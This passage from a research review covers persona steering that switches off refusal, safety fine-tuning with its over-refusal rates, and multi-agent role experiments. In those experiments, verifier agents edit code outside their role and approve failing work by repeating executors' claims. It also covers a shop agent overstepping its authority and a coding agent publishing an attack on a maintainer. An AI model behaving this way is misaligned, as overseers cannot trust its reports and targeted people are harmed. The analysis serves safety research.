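| Strengthened, then a random component removed two layers later | 1.6% | 32.3% |

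Removing the character component brought Llama's refusal rate back to 96.8 per cent, within a point of where it started, while removing a random component left it at 1.6 per cent. Zhong and Li conclude that the model still computes that it should refuse, but that the character, which they compare to a gate, stops this from reaching the answer. Adding the refusal direction late in the network restored Llama's refusal rate to between 43 and 66 per cent, while adding it early restored the rate to only 2.6 per cent, which supports their view.

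The figure of 96.8 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers removed the component at the layer where they had just added it, which mostly undoes their own change. The result from two layers later is more informative, since the model had by then processed the altered activation, and refusal still recovered to 85.9 per cent. The random component was a lenient comparison, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions barely overlaps with the activation, so removing it hardly changes anything. Removing the direction of another trait, such as patience, would have been a harder test.

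The design also determines part of the conclusion. Zhong and Li inserted the character partway through the network, so it could interfere only with later processing. A persona in the system prompt is present from the first layer and might also change how the model recognises harm.

The fall in refusal from 97.4 to 1.6 per cent also should not be read as the effect of a persona, because steering at that strength damaged the model as well as making it compliant. Of the altered Llama outputs, 56.2 per cent were degenerate, mostly incoherent text, and only 42.2 per cent answered the request. By contrast, the twelve ordinary persona prompts in Hu and colleagues' study left average refusal in the same two models within one percentage point of the default.

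The experiment is still the best evidence that something related to character can switch off refusal in these models, and that refusal can return when that influence disappears. It is unknown whether refusal in an unaltered model depends on the same component, because Zhong and Li did not test removing that component without first strengthening it. They also tested only two models, both small.

### Training a safe role into the weights

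If a character can suppress refusal, a developer might try to train in a character that supports it. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*. Their method, safe-role fine-tuning, starts with a detailed description of a fictional person who is honest, kind and principled, and competent at almost everything a language model does. It then has four steps:

1. The researchers collected 609 questions from two personality tests and a survey of social values.
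2. A larger model, Qwen3-Max, answered each question as the safe character and checked the answers for consistency.
3. It rewrote the questions as everyday situations. "I make friends easily", for example, became a question about meeting neighbours after a move.
4. The researchers added 240 harmful requests with refusals in the character's voice, and fine-tuned six small models on the whole set without the character description.

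For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal amount of text, consisting of ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same 240 requests. The table shows the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer, averaged over five tests (lower is better). The last two columns show how often the trained models fully answered the safe but alarmingly worded questions in XSTest.

| Model | Unsafe answers, untreated | Plain refusals | Safe role | Safe questions answered, plain refusals | Safe role |
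|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 73.6% | 7.7% | 1.8% | 24.4% | 42.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8% | 15.3% | 8.7% | 30.0% | 54.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.6% | 14.1% | 14.4% | 24.0% | 35.6% |
| LRC-4B | 37.2% | 22.2% | 18.8% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.1% | 20.6% | 21.9% | 26.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.5% | 0.9% | 3.5% | 56.8% | 66.4% |

The safe role did best on models that had not been instruction-tuned. It also worked better than plain refusals in a harder test that bypasses a model's usual opening refusal. The Llama model gave unsafe answers in 16.5 per cent of cases with the safe role and 42.6 per cent with plain refusals. Neither kind of training changed average scores on nine general benchmarks much.

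The results are worse for the two instruction-tuned models, which are closest to what a developer would use. In the five tests, both gave more unsafe answers with the safe role than with plain refusals. In the harder test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's share of unsafe answers rose from 22.5 per cent with no extra training to 28.6 per cent with the safe role. Pang and colleagues suggest that a character left by earlier training resists the new one.

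Over-refusal remains high. With the safe role, Llama fully answered only 54 per cent of the safe questions. The paper reports that the models without this training answered most of them but does not compare the figures, so it is hard to judge how much the training reduced helpfulness. A version without the everyday situations led to even fewer unsafe answers on most models, but with it Gemma fully answered only 9.6 per cent of safe questions.

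The models also may not have acquired a character. Pang and colleagues measured this by the consistency of a model's answers to a different personality questionnaire, where lower scores mean more consistent answers. Gemma became far safer, yet its score barely changed, from 1.04 to 1.00. Qwen3-4B-Instruct became much less consistent, from 0.20 to 0.91. Either the questionnaire is a poor measure, or much of the safety came from something other than a stable personality, such as more varied examples of principled answers. Zhang's experiment with a creed supports the second explanation, because similar commitments without identity language did better.

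### Training on personality statements

Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) went further and trained without any harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* uses 66 short statements from a public collection of personality test items. All describe undesirable traits related to conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability, such as "I insult people", and the model learns to reply that it does not agree.

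Ordinary fine-tuning on so little text would probably teach a model only to disagree with such statements. The researchers therefore made the task harder inside the model, with a technique called latent adversarial training. For each statement x, the model computes an activation f(x). The training program searches for a small change δ to this activation that pushes the model as strongly as possible towards agreement:

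δ* = the δ with length at most ε that makes "I do not agree" least likely, given f(x) + δ

It then adjusts the model to disagree even when the activation is changed to f(x) + δ*, and repeats the process. The adjustments go into an adapter like the one in PRISM. Training takes minutes on a single GPU.

On Qwen3-8B, 30 steps of this training reduced the success rates of direct harmful requests and five kinds of attack to nearly zero, with little or no loss on benchmarks for knowledge, maths and truthfulness. Latent adversarial training used 4,947 harmful requests, 75 times as many examples as this method. The method worked less well on Mistral-7B, which initially had weaker safety training. Direct requests still succeeded 33 per cent of the time, down from 79 per cent, although the success rates of three kinds of attack fell to between 1 and 3 per cent.

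Merzouk and colleagues measured how often models refused harmless requests, using OR-Bench-Hard, a set of 1,000 that look dangerous. Qwen3-8B refused 53 per cent of them before the personality training and 66 per cent after it. The comparison model, trained on explicit harmful requests, refused 99 per cent. The personality training is clearly the better of the two, but a team whose verifier handles security code all day would notice 13 extra refusals in every 100 harmless requests.

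Most puzzlingly, three variations of the training also eventually produced low attack success, though the models lost much more general ability. One model learned reversed answers, agreeing with "I insult people" and disagreeing with kind statements. Another learned shuffled answers, and a third learned traits unrelated to safety, such as an interest in art. Good character cannot explain why a model trained to endorse insults resists attacks, so some of the protection must come from the adversarial training itself, or from damage that leaves the model less able to give a useful answer of any kind. The personality statements seem to matter mainly for preserving the model's abilities.

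All three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not design an attack specifically against their method. They also ran every test with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so it is unknown whether the protection would hold if the prompt assigned a different persona.

### A trained character and a prompted one

In the most direct comparison, Pang and colleagues put the full description of the safe character in the system prompt of the untreated LRC-4B and compared that model with the version they had fine-tuned.

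| LRC-4B | Unsafe answers, five tests | Unsafe answers, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 37.2% | 24.7% |
| Safe character in the prompt | 33.0% | 16.7% |
| Plain refusals, trained | 22.2% | 12.7% |
| Safe role, trained | 18.8% | 5.0% |

The trained character reduced unsafe answers by 18 points in the five tests, and the prompted one by only 4. Pang and colleagues attribute the gap to storing the character in the model's parameters, where it does not have to compete with hostile instructions as a prompt does. But the fine-tuned model was also trained on 240 refusals that the prompted model was not given. Plain refusals alone account for 15 of the 18 points, and the character adds about 3, or nearly 8 in the harder test. A fair comparison would train the character without any refusals, or put examples of refusal in the prompt as well.

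Training does not make a character permanent either. The default assistant is a character trained on far more data than either of these methods uses. It still drifted within 15 turns in Lu and colleagues' conversations, and they describe models as only "loosely tethered" to this character. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Merzouk and colleagues tested their models in long conversations.

The choice also depends on how many characters the company needs. With prompts, the company can give one model three characters and change them in a minute. Fine-tuning gives all three agents the same character, unless the company trains and maintains a separate adapter for each. The three agents should arguably share a safe character, with prompts describing their different jobs.

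## Experiments on teams of agents: named roles, tools and enforced limits

If the company's three agents share one model and one trained character, they differ only in their prompts, their tools and the permissions the software enforces. Researchers have begun to vary these separately. In the most direct test, job titles had no measurable effect on the work. In a larger study, agents often acted outside roles that were set only in their prompts. Permissions sharply reduced one kind of overstepping without detectably changing how many tasks succeeded. However, verifiers working under permissions still approved much failing work.

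### Job titles, tools and procedures

A role might help an agent by giving it an identity or by giving it an ability. To separate the two, *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) kept the model and tasks fixed and changed only what came with the role. GPT-4o-mini, working alone, wrote machine-learning programs to make predictions from datasets, such as predicting Yelp star ratings. The researchers ran the programs and scored their predictions, so sounding like an expert could not raise the score.

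The experiment compared an agent given no role with agents given one of four job titles (data scientist, researcher, data analyst or engineer). The comparison was then repeated in three variations: one in which the agent also wrote itself a plan, one in which it had a tool that described the dataset, including column types and the number of missing values, and one in which it received an expert's instructions for carrying out the analysis.

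The table gives F1 scores for the four datasets in which the program had to choose a category. F1 combines precision (the share of the program's positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of true cases that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Condition | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No role | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| Job title | 37.3 | 34.8–35.0 | 41.9 | 65.0–65.8 |
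| Job title and plan | 37.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 | 65.0–66.0 |
| Tool, no role | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
| Tool and job title | 62.0–78.6 | 18.7–32.7 | 38.9–41.0 | 64.6–65.7 |
| Expert instructions, no role | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |

The job titles did not improve results compared with no role, with or without a plan. On a fifth dataset, where the program predicted a number, the average error was 0.067 with every title and without one. Scores this similar suggest that the model wrote almost the same program each time. This result is consistent with the small effects of expert personas on exam questions, and extends that finding to a task where the agent has to write a working program.

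The tool raised the score on WiFi, lowered it on EU-IT and made little difference on Yelp and Volkert. Orogat and colleagues conclude that a tool helps when the agent lacks information about the data, but not when it lacks a method.

The WiFi gain is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The published precision, recall and F1 figures fit a test set of only 20 cases, with 9 classified correctly without the tool and 13 with it. They also imply that the two tests used different cases, apparently ten of each category without the tool, and 13 of one and 7 of the other with it. A program that always guessed the more common category would therefore also have got 13 right in the test with the tool. The highest score, 78.6 for a researcher with the tool, fits 14 correct answers and an F1 calculated for one category instead of averaged over both.

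The expert instructions produced the largest gains, but some are suspiciously large. With a job title added, F1 for predicting Yelp star ratings reached 100, which may mean that the program had access to the answers or was scored on data it had learned from. On EU-IT, the instructions alone added less than two points. Each configuration ran only once, on one fairly old model, and Orogat and colleagues say that the effect may differ for models that follow instructions better.

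Agents don't always use the tools they are given. In a separate trip-planning example, GPT-4o-mini never called a tool when its prompt described the tool as optional, but did call it when the prompt named it as the way to get prices. Claude Opus 5 called it in both cases. A developer can instead have the software run the tool as a fixed step. The company could run its tests this way before every review, whatever the executor's prompt says.

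The choice of model for each role can matter a great deal, even when the role's name does not. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested four models in every combination of planner and executor. On a set of software repairs, GPT-5.4 as planner with MiniMax-M2.7 as executor scored 44 points above what teams using only one of these models would have scored at the same cost. With the models swapped, the team scored 8 points below that standard. A company that uses one model throughout cannot apply this finding.

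### How TeamBench separates the roles

Kim and colleagues designed TeamBench to show whether the planner, executor and verifier each do their own job. When a team passes a task, the finished code alone doesn't show whether its members cooperated or one agent did everything.

Their software runs each agent in its own container, an isolated environment that holds only the files the agent may use.

| | Planner | Executor | Verifier |
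|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full requirements | Yes | No | Yes |
| Read the code | No | Yes | Yes |
| Edit the code | No | Yes | No |
| Run commands | No | Yes | No |
| Give the final verdict | No | No | Yes |

The executor receives a short brief and whatever the planner sends it. The verifier can read the code and the executor's test logs but cannot run tests. No single agent can do all three of the following: read the requirements, change the code and approve the result.

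The benchmark has 851 task templates, of which 650 come from bug reports in public software projects. A script checks each finished task and gives a partial score, which is the share of checks that succeed. A task passes only if the work meets every check, apart from a paperwork check on the verdict file.

Separate agents have to pass information to each other, and much of it may be lost. Kim and colleagues counted important terms from the requirements, such as field names, in 792 runs. The planner's messages contained 79 per cent of them on average, while the executor's commands and their output contained 24 per cent. The second figure may understate what reached the executor, which could have acted on some terms without repeating them. Even so, the company risks a similar loss, because its planner has to pass on the requirement that exports leave out payment details.

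### Do agents keep to roles that exist only in a prompt?

The main comparison used 25 tasks, three model families and two versions of each task. Every combination ran with prompt-only roles, with enforced roles, and with enforced roles plus a shared message history, for a planned total of 450 runs. Of these, 400 were valid, including 298 in the first two conditions.

| | Prompt-only | Enforced |
|---|---|---|
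| Valid runs | 150 | 148 |
| Pass rate | 42.7% | 40.5% |
| Verifier attempts to edit code | 256 | 72 |
| Times the executor did planning | 261 | 416 |
| Average share of turns outside the role | 6.4% | 6.2% |

Verifiers limited only by their prompts tried to edit the code 256 times, or 1.7 times per run. These attempts could succeed because the agents shared their tools. Enforcing permissions in software reduced the number of attempts to 72 and made it impossible for verifiers to edit the code through their assigned tools.

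The overall rate of acting outside the role was barely lower in the enforced runs than in the prompt-only ones, because executors did more planning. Verifier edits and executor planning totalled 517 events in the prompt-only runs and 488 in the enforced ones. The two behaviours have very different consequences for safety. An executor that makes its own plan may waste effort or miss a requirement, whereas a verifier that edits the code and then approves it has removed the only separate check.

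The fall in edit attempts probably has more than one cause. All three agents shared a message history in the prompt-only condition, while the enforced condition separated their histories as well as their permissions. A verifier with the executor's commands in its transcript may continue the executor's work. An executor that cannot see how the planner reached its plan may also need to work out more itself, which could explain the extra planning.

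The third condition could help separate these causes, because it combined enforced permissions with a shared history. Its agents acted outside their roles in 8.9 per cent of turns, more than in either other condition. This suggests that a shared history encourages agents to do each other's jobs. But 48 of the 150 planned runs are missing, mainly because one model ran out of quota, so the remaining runs are not a fair sample of all three model families.

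The size of the fall, from 256 attempts to 72, is also less certain than it looks from the counts. A few runs in which the verifier tried repeatedly could account for much of the 256. The planned test of role compliance gave p = 0.038, but 0.113 after correction for the study's three tests. The fall is large enough to take seriously, but another study should repeat the experiment, preferably counting the runs with at least one attempt as well as the total number of attempts.

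### Why an undetected difference is not equality

Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in pass rates between prompt-only and enforced roles, but their experiment was too small to rule out that enforcement lowers them.

Enforced teams passed 2.2 points less often. If the runs were independent, a 95 per cent interval for the difference would be:

difference ± 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂) = −2.2 ± 11.2 points

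Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of runs. The data are therefore compatible with anything from enforcement lowering the pass rate by 13 points to raising it by 9. The calculation is rough because pairing runs on the same task may narrow the interval, and using only 25 tasks may widen it.

To show that two designs perform about equally well, researchers first have to decide how large a difference would matter. If the company would accept a loss of up to 5 points, it would need a confidence interval that lies entirely between −5 and +5. With pass rates around 40 per cent, even an interval of ±5 points would take about 750 runs per condition, five times as many as TeamBench has.

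Enforcement did not cause performance to collapse, and the best estimate of the loss is small. A company that wants to keep review separate from editing has good reason to accept that loss, but should measure it on its own tasks.

### Verifiers that approve failing work

Permissions can stop a verifier from changing the code but don't ensure that it reads the code carefully. To measure how well verifiers judge, Kim and colleagues tested all 27 ways of assigning three models to the three roles, running each combination on three versions of 25 tasks. Of the 2,025 runs, 1,083 produced both a verifier's verdict and a score from the checking script.

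| Verifier's model | Failing work approved | Passing work rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 36.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 77.0% | 18.6% |
| All three | 49.4% | 6.6% |

When verifiers gave a verdict on failing work, they approved it 49.4 per cent of the time. Gemini-3 Flash approved 77 per cent of failing work and 81 per cent of passing work, so its verdict carried almost no information. Overall, 384 of 669 approvals (57 per cent) were for work that failed, which makes approval poor evidence that the work was sound. Rejections were much more reliable, with 394 of 414 correct.

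The other 942 runs had no usable verdict, because the verifier or the surrounding software failed to finish. If one counts all of them as failing work that the verifier rejected, the approval rate falls to 22.3 per cent:

384 / (778 + 942) = 22.3%

How much failing work gets through depends on what the software does when the verifier gives no verdict. If the software blocks the change, 22.3 per cent is the better estimate. If it releases any change that the verifier has not rejected, missing verdicts act as approvals, and the figure becomes (384 + 942) / 1,720, or 77 per cent. The company should make its system block a change until it is explicitly approved.

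Kim and colleagues found three patterns in the 384 wrong approvals. Some verifiers, most often Haiku, approved without opening the executor's evidence. Others, most often Gemini, repeated the executor's claim that the work was complete. Still others tried to rewrite the code instead of judging it. In the first two patterns, the verifier did not follow the prompt, which tells it to check every requirement.

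Some of the approvals may be more reasonable than they appear. Work that fails one check out of ten counts as failing, and the checking scripts themselves have faults. Of the 90 tasks in TeamBench's main ranking, only 58 have a solution known to pass. On tasks that met the researchers' audit criteria, verifiers approved 38.7 per cent of failing work, which is lower but still a serious problem. The three models are also small, cheap versions within their families, and the verifiers could not run tests. A stronger model that could run them might do much better.

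People did not do obviously better in a pilot with the same division of roles. In all 11 sessions with three human participants, the person acting as verifier approved the work, though none of it passed every check. Some of this work may have been correct, because the researchers could not fully reproduce one of the tests afterwards. When one person worked with two agents, the median session lasted three minutes, and 16 of 17 sessions ended in approval, while the script passed the work in four. Human approval is therefore not necessarily a strong check either.

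### When a team does better than one agent

In a set of 155 tasks that used Gemini-3 Flash for every role, removing the verifier raised the average partial score by 5.5 points. A lenient verifier cannot lower a score just by approving code, because approval leaves the code unchanged. The loss must come from the verifier's feedback when it does not approve, or from the time the extra exchange takes.

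One repair to Django, a widely used web framework, shows how this can happen. The executor had written a change that would have improved the score, but the verifier asked for an extra safeguard, and the executor broke a previously passing test while adding it. The verifier helped in another task, where the requirements specified which of three conflicting file layouts was correct. The planner passed this on, and the verifier rejected two attempts that broke the build. The team passed every check, while a single agent with full access scored 0.45.

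Across the 155 tasks, the full team scored 0.5 points more than one agent, a difference that chance could explain. Kim and colleagues divided the tasks into five equal groups by the single agent's score. The team scored 15.7 points higher than the single agent in the lowest-scoring group and 8.8 points higher in the next, but 7 to 10 points lower in the other three. The researchers conclude that teams improve results on tasks a single agent fails and worsen them on tasks it can already do.

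This is plausible, but the method would show some of the same pattern even if teams had no effect. Suppose every score were a coin toss, 0 or 1, for both the single agent and the team. The team would average 0.5 on any group of tasks, so it would appear to gain 0.5 where the single agent had scored 0 and lose 0.5 where it had scored 1. Real scores depend much less on luck, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Sorting tasks by one set of single-agent runs and comparing the team with another set would remove the problem.

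Results for other models further complicate the findings. The table gives the share of the 90 ranked tasks that each model passed, omitting four small open-weight models that failed mostly because they could not use the tools reliably. The second column shows results for an agent working alone without the full requirements.

| Model | One agent | One agent, brief only | Team without verifier | Full team |
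|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 33.3% | 23.3% | 24.4% | 28.9% |
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 27.8% | 22.2% | 25.6% | 28.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.8% | 25.6% | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3 Flash | 13.3% | 18.9% | 27.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.2% | 31.1% | 1.1% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 35.6% | 34.4% | 27.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.8% | 27.8% | 6.7% | 27.8% |
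| Gemini-3.1 Flash Lite | 5.6% | 21.1% | 17.8% | 17.8% |

Removing the verifier lowered the pass rate for six of these nine models and raised it for two, one of them Gemini-3 Flash. The 5.5-point gain comes from one model, which was among the weakest verifiers, so it does not justify removing verifiers in general. Many of the differences are only two to four tasks.

Oddly, the first two columns show that the five models that did worst alone all did better when they could not see the full requirements. Sonnet rose from 7.8 to 27.8 per cent, the same as its full team. Either long requirements confused these agents, or something in the single-agent runs caused failures that had little to do with the task. Either way, these teams' large gains over one agent are weak evidence that cooperation helped.

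The clearest benefit came from giving the planner a specialised tool. In a small additional study of five tasks with three Gemini models, the planner could use an analysis program, such as a security scanner. The analysis raised teams' scores from 44.9 to 60.6 per cent, with gains on all five tasks. Jiang and colleagues also report that, in a pilot, adding a third role to make a team of planner, verifier and executor raised accuracy by up to 9.4 per cent over the best two-agent team at a similar cost. That was their best result, so a typical gain is likely to be smaller.

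### A reviewer that approves too rarely

*Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that reviewers approved too little, whereas TeamBench's verifiers had approved too much. Its teams solved competition mathematics and college science problems. Each team's planner, executor and reviewer worked through a problem up to six times. Whenever the reviewer approved an answer, the team submitted it to an evaluator that had the correct answer. The evaluator either accepted the submission, which ended the run, or rejected it and gave a hint.

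The researchers compared this team with one in which all three agents had the same short prompt, which told them only that they were solving the problem together. Both teams used the same model and the same number of steps, and could receive the same kind of feedback. These are the results for Gemma 4 31B on 1,600 mathematics problems:

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| All three agents give their own answer in the first cycle | 0.0% | 97.4% |
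| First graded answer correct | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Submissions after a wrong first answer, including that answer | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Final answer correct | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The role prompts divided the work between the planner and the executor but did not produce better first answers. Without the prompts, the planner solved the problem itself, and the executor largely repeated the calculation. Roles did not improve first answers for Llama 3.3 70B either, and gpt-oss-120b did 5 points better without them.

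The team without roles corrected more of its mistakes in all five combinations of model and subject. This seems to be mainly because it asked for feedback more often. In 84 of the 316 cases where Gemma's first graded answer was wrong, the reviewer never approved anything, so the team with roles never received a hint.

To test this, Yang and colleagues kept the role prompts but submitted the answer in every cycle, whatever the reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the share of mistakes that the team corrected rose from 19.8 to 61.3 per cent. The team without roles corrected 54.9 per cent of its own mistakes on the same problems. The result is strong because the prompts stayed the same, though it comes from one run with one model.

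Roles had some benefits. The team with roles called the evaluator less often, which matters when each evaluation takes an engineer's time. It may also have made slightly better use of each verdict. When the researchers stopped the team without roles after the same number of verdicts, the team with roles corrected 0.9 points more mistakes (interval −1.4 to +3.3). After they allowed for a fault in the scoring, its lead was 2.9 points (interval +0.4 to +5.4).

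That comparison also shows how hard it is to demonstrate equality. Before the scoring correction, the difference met the researchers' standard for equivalence, a margin of 5 points either way. But in 507 of the 998 pairs, the team with roles received only one verdict, so neither team could correct anything and the pair had to be a tie. On the other 491 pairs, the difference no longer met the standard.

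#### Enforcing roles through message formats

Like TeamBench, Yang and colleagues enforced the division of labour, but they did so by requiring each agent to write its message in a fixed format. The planner's format had no place for a final answer, which stopped planners from submitting answers but not from doing the calculations. In a sample of these runs, a model acting as judge still found no real division of labour in 7 to 19 per cent of first cycles.

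Llama benefited most from the fixed formats. Its reviewer had almost never approved anything before, and the share of mistakes corrected rose from 1.4 to 13.9 per cent. However, agents sometimes failed to produce a valid message after several attempts, and between 8 and 17 per cent of runs never finished. When those runs are counted as failures, final accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Gemma and 0.5 for gpt-oss, and rose by 1.8 for Llama. Only Gemma's loss was statistically significant. If the unfinished runs are excluded, all three models appear to gain, because the remaining runs are the ones that went well.

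A file permission is easier for an agent to work with than a strict message format. An agent that attempts a forbidden edit gets an error and can continue with its job, but one that cannot produce the required format may be unable to do anything. This may be why TeamBench's enforcement caused no visible problem of this kind.

#### The same caution in a different setting

The reviewer's reluctance to approve answers lowered accuracy because a wrong submission was not penalised and brought a useful hint. When the company's verifier approves code, however, that code may go to customers. In that setting, the 84 wrong answers that Gemma's reviewer never approved would count as faults stopped. We would also need to know how many correct answers it held back to tell whether it was careful or merely reluctant.

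A reviewer's reluctance to approve depends heavily on the model, even with the same role prompt. After a wrong first answer on the mathematics problems, Llama's reviewer approved 1 per cent of the time, Gemma's 25 per cent and gpt-oss's 53 per cent. These figures leave out the cycles in which the rules or the lack of feedback made a difference. The company therefore cannot tell how strict its verifier is from the words "sceptical safety monitor". It has to measure this on its own model, and again whenever it changes the model.

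### What coding tasks can and cannot show about safety

Coding tasks are good for testing whether agents respect boundaries, because each edit leaves a record. They can also measure whether a verifier catches faults, which is a large part of what the company wants it to do.

However, a task can pass despite a safety failure. If a verifier approves its own repair, the task may pass and the customer may get better software, but another change approved the same way might expose payment details. Equal pass rates therefore do not show that prompt-only and enforced roles are equally safe.

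A boundary violation is not necessarily dangerous, and most of TeamBench's verifiers were probably trying to fix bugs. The main comparison did not test how they would respond to a harmful request from a user or an attempt by another agent to deceive them. The benchmark includes security problems and tasks with misleading material planted in the files, but its overall approval rates combine all kinds of fault, so approving work with a badly named field counts the same as approving work with a security hole.

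Orogat and colleagues propose more direct measurements for future benchmarks, including how often agents use tools without authorisation and how far malicious instructions spread between agents, neither of which can be calculated from a pass rate.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a team completes n runs without a certain violation, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 2 per cent after 150 runs. At that rate, a company with 1,000 reviews a month would see about 20 violations a month. Denying the verifier write access prevents writes without relying on such an estimate, provided that the permission has no gaps. No permission can guarantee a correct verdict, so the company still depends on tests with known faults, which should include some that expose payment details.

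## Agents with assigned characters in real use

Deployed agents may run for months, handle money and deal with strangers, whereas teams in experiments such as TeamBench work on short tasks that a script can check. Two deployments are well documented first-hand: a shop in Anthropic's offices where one agent managed another, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a volunteer for rejecting its work. The manager was much more lenient than its character suggested, while the coding agent behaved much as its character file described. Nobody ran either agent without its character for comparison, so the character's effect is uncertain.

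### A shopkeeper and its manager

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports on the second phase of an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop for the company's staff. In the first phase, an agent called Claudius worked alone. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its system prompt, which included the line "You are the owner of a vending machine" and gave it the task of making a profit. Claudius lost money, partly because it gave discounts and free items to almost anyone who asked. For the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, gave it two colleagues.

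| Agent | Job | Tools and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius | Run the shop and deal with customers | Customer records, stock list with purchase costs, web browser; no means of paying suppliers without a human |
| Seymour Cash | As CEO, set targets and approve financial decisions | A tool for setting objectives, and a private channel to Claudius |
| Clothius | Design and order T-shirts, hats and other merchandise | Design and ordering tools |

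Cash played a demanding executive. In one message, it told Claudius that all financial decisions needed the CEO's approval and that no price could have a margin below 50 per cent. The message ended, "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." Anthropic quotes Cash's messages but not its system prompt, so it is unclear how much of this manner came from the developers' instructions and how much the model added.

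After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved. Cash also refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The store loses the whole price of an item when it gives a refund or credit, but only part of the price when it gives a discount.

A shop can lose more money even as it gives fewer discounts. Suppose it gives 100 discounts of $3 and 20 refunds of $15 each month, which costs it $600. If discounts fall by 80 per cent and refunds triple, the discounts cost $60 and the refunds $900, so the shop loses $360 more than before. Anthropic doesn't publish the amounts or the number of refunds per sale. Some of the increase in refunds may come from its shop's expansion to New York and London.

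In at least one case, Claudius did not apply the approval rule before acting. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer and began negotiating a wage. It said that this "would need CEO approval anyway" only after someone else pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Anthropic does not say whether the software enforced the CEO's approval for other decisions.

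The manager also missed problems. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead when a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. In another incident, Claudius confused a vote on the CEO's name with an election for CEO, and announced that an employee called Mihir had won. The humans in charge had to take back control and give it to Cash. An agent can apparently be persuaded that someone else holds a role when that role exists only in words.

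### What Anthropic credits for the improvement

The shop did much better in the second phase, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Anthropic writes that the business may have started to make money "in spite of the CEO, rather than because of it", and lists procedures among the most effective changes. For example, developers prompted Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request for a new product. Claudius then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but they were more realistic.

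These procedures were also text in a prompt, so the case suggests that instructions about a particular step worked better than a character with general authority, not that prompts are useless. Similarly, in Orogat and colleagues' experiment, job titles made no difference and an expert's instructions produced the largest gains. Cash's leniency also resembles that of TeamBench's verifiers, which approved about half of the failing work they judged, but the two rates are not directly comparable because nobody checked how many of Claudius's requests deserved a refusal.

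Anthropic considers Clothius a more successful addition than Cash, partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs. Clothius also had its own tools and sold products that people wanted, so the separation can't fully explain its success. Anthropic thinks Cash was less successful because it ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses.

The agents' conversations at night also suggest that the model mattered more than the character. Staff sometimes found in the morning that Cash and Claudius had spent hours exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic compares this to a tendency it had already documented in Claude, so the CEO's character probably did not cause the behaviour, though it did not prevent it either. The agents presumably had few customers at night, so the pattern fits Lu and colleagues' finding that practical requests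 keep a model near its default character. Anthropic eventually stopped most of these conversations with more forceful prompts.

The contribution of each change is a matter of judgement. The developers replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote the instructions, added tools and kept adjusting the system throughout. Many customers had been trying to trick Claudius for fun, and Anthropic says they grew tired of asking for deals. That could have reduced discounts even if Cash had approved everything.

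Claudius could not buy anything without a human because it had no access to a payment interface. This safeguard did not depend on how any agent understood its role, though Claudius could still agree to a bad contract, such as one for onions.

### An agent attacks a maintainer of matplotlib

The coding agent, MJ Rathbun, worked with much less supervision. It ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people operate agents on their own computers. OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which both the owner and the agent can edit. Scott Shambaugh, the target of the attack, is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts, gives the fullest account, and the AI Incident Database (2026), a public collection of reports on AI failures, keeps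 a copy of the first post. The main events were:

1. On 10 February 2026, the agent proposed a small change to make matplotlib's code faster.
2. Shambaugh closed the proposal. Matplotlib requires a human who understands any new code, and he had prepared this task as an exercise for new programmers.
3. The agent looked up his earlier contributions and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice and insecurity. It linked to the post from the closed proposal.
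4. In a second post, it listed the lessons it had drawn, including "Fight back".
5. It later apologised, and went on proposing changes to other projects.
6. About six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously and published the character file.

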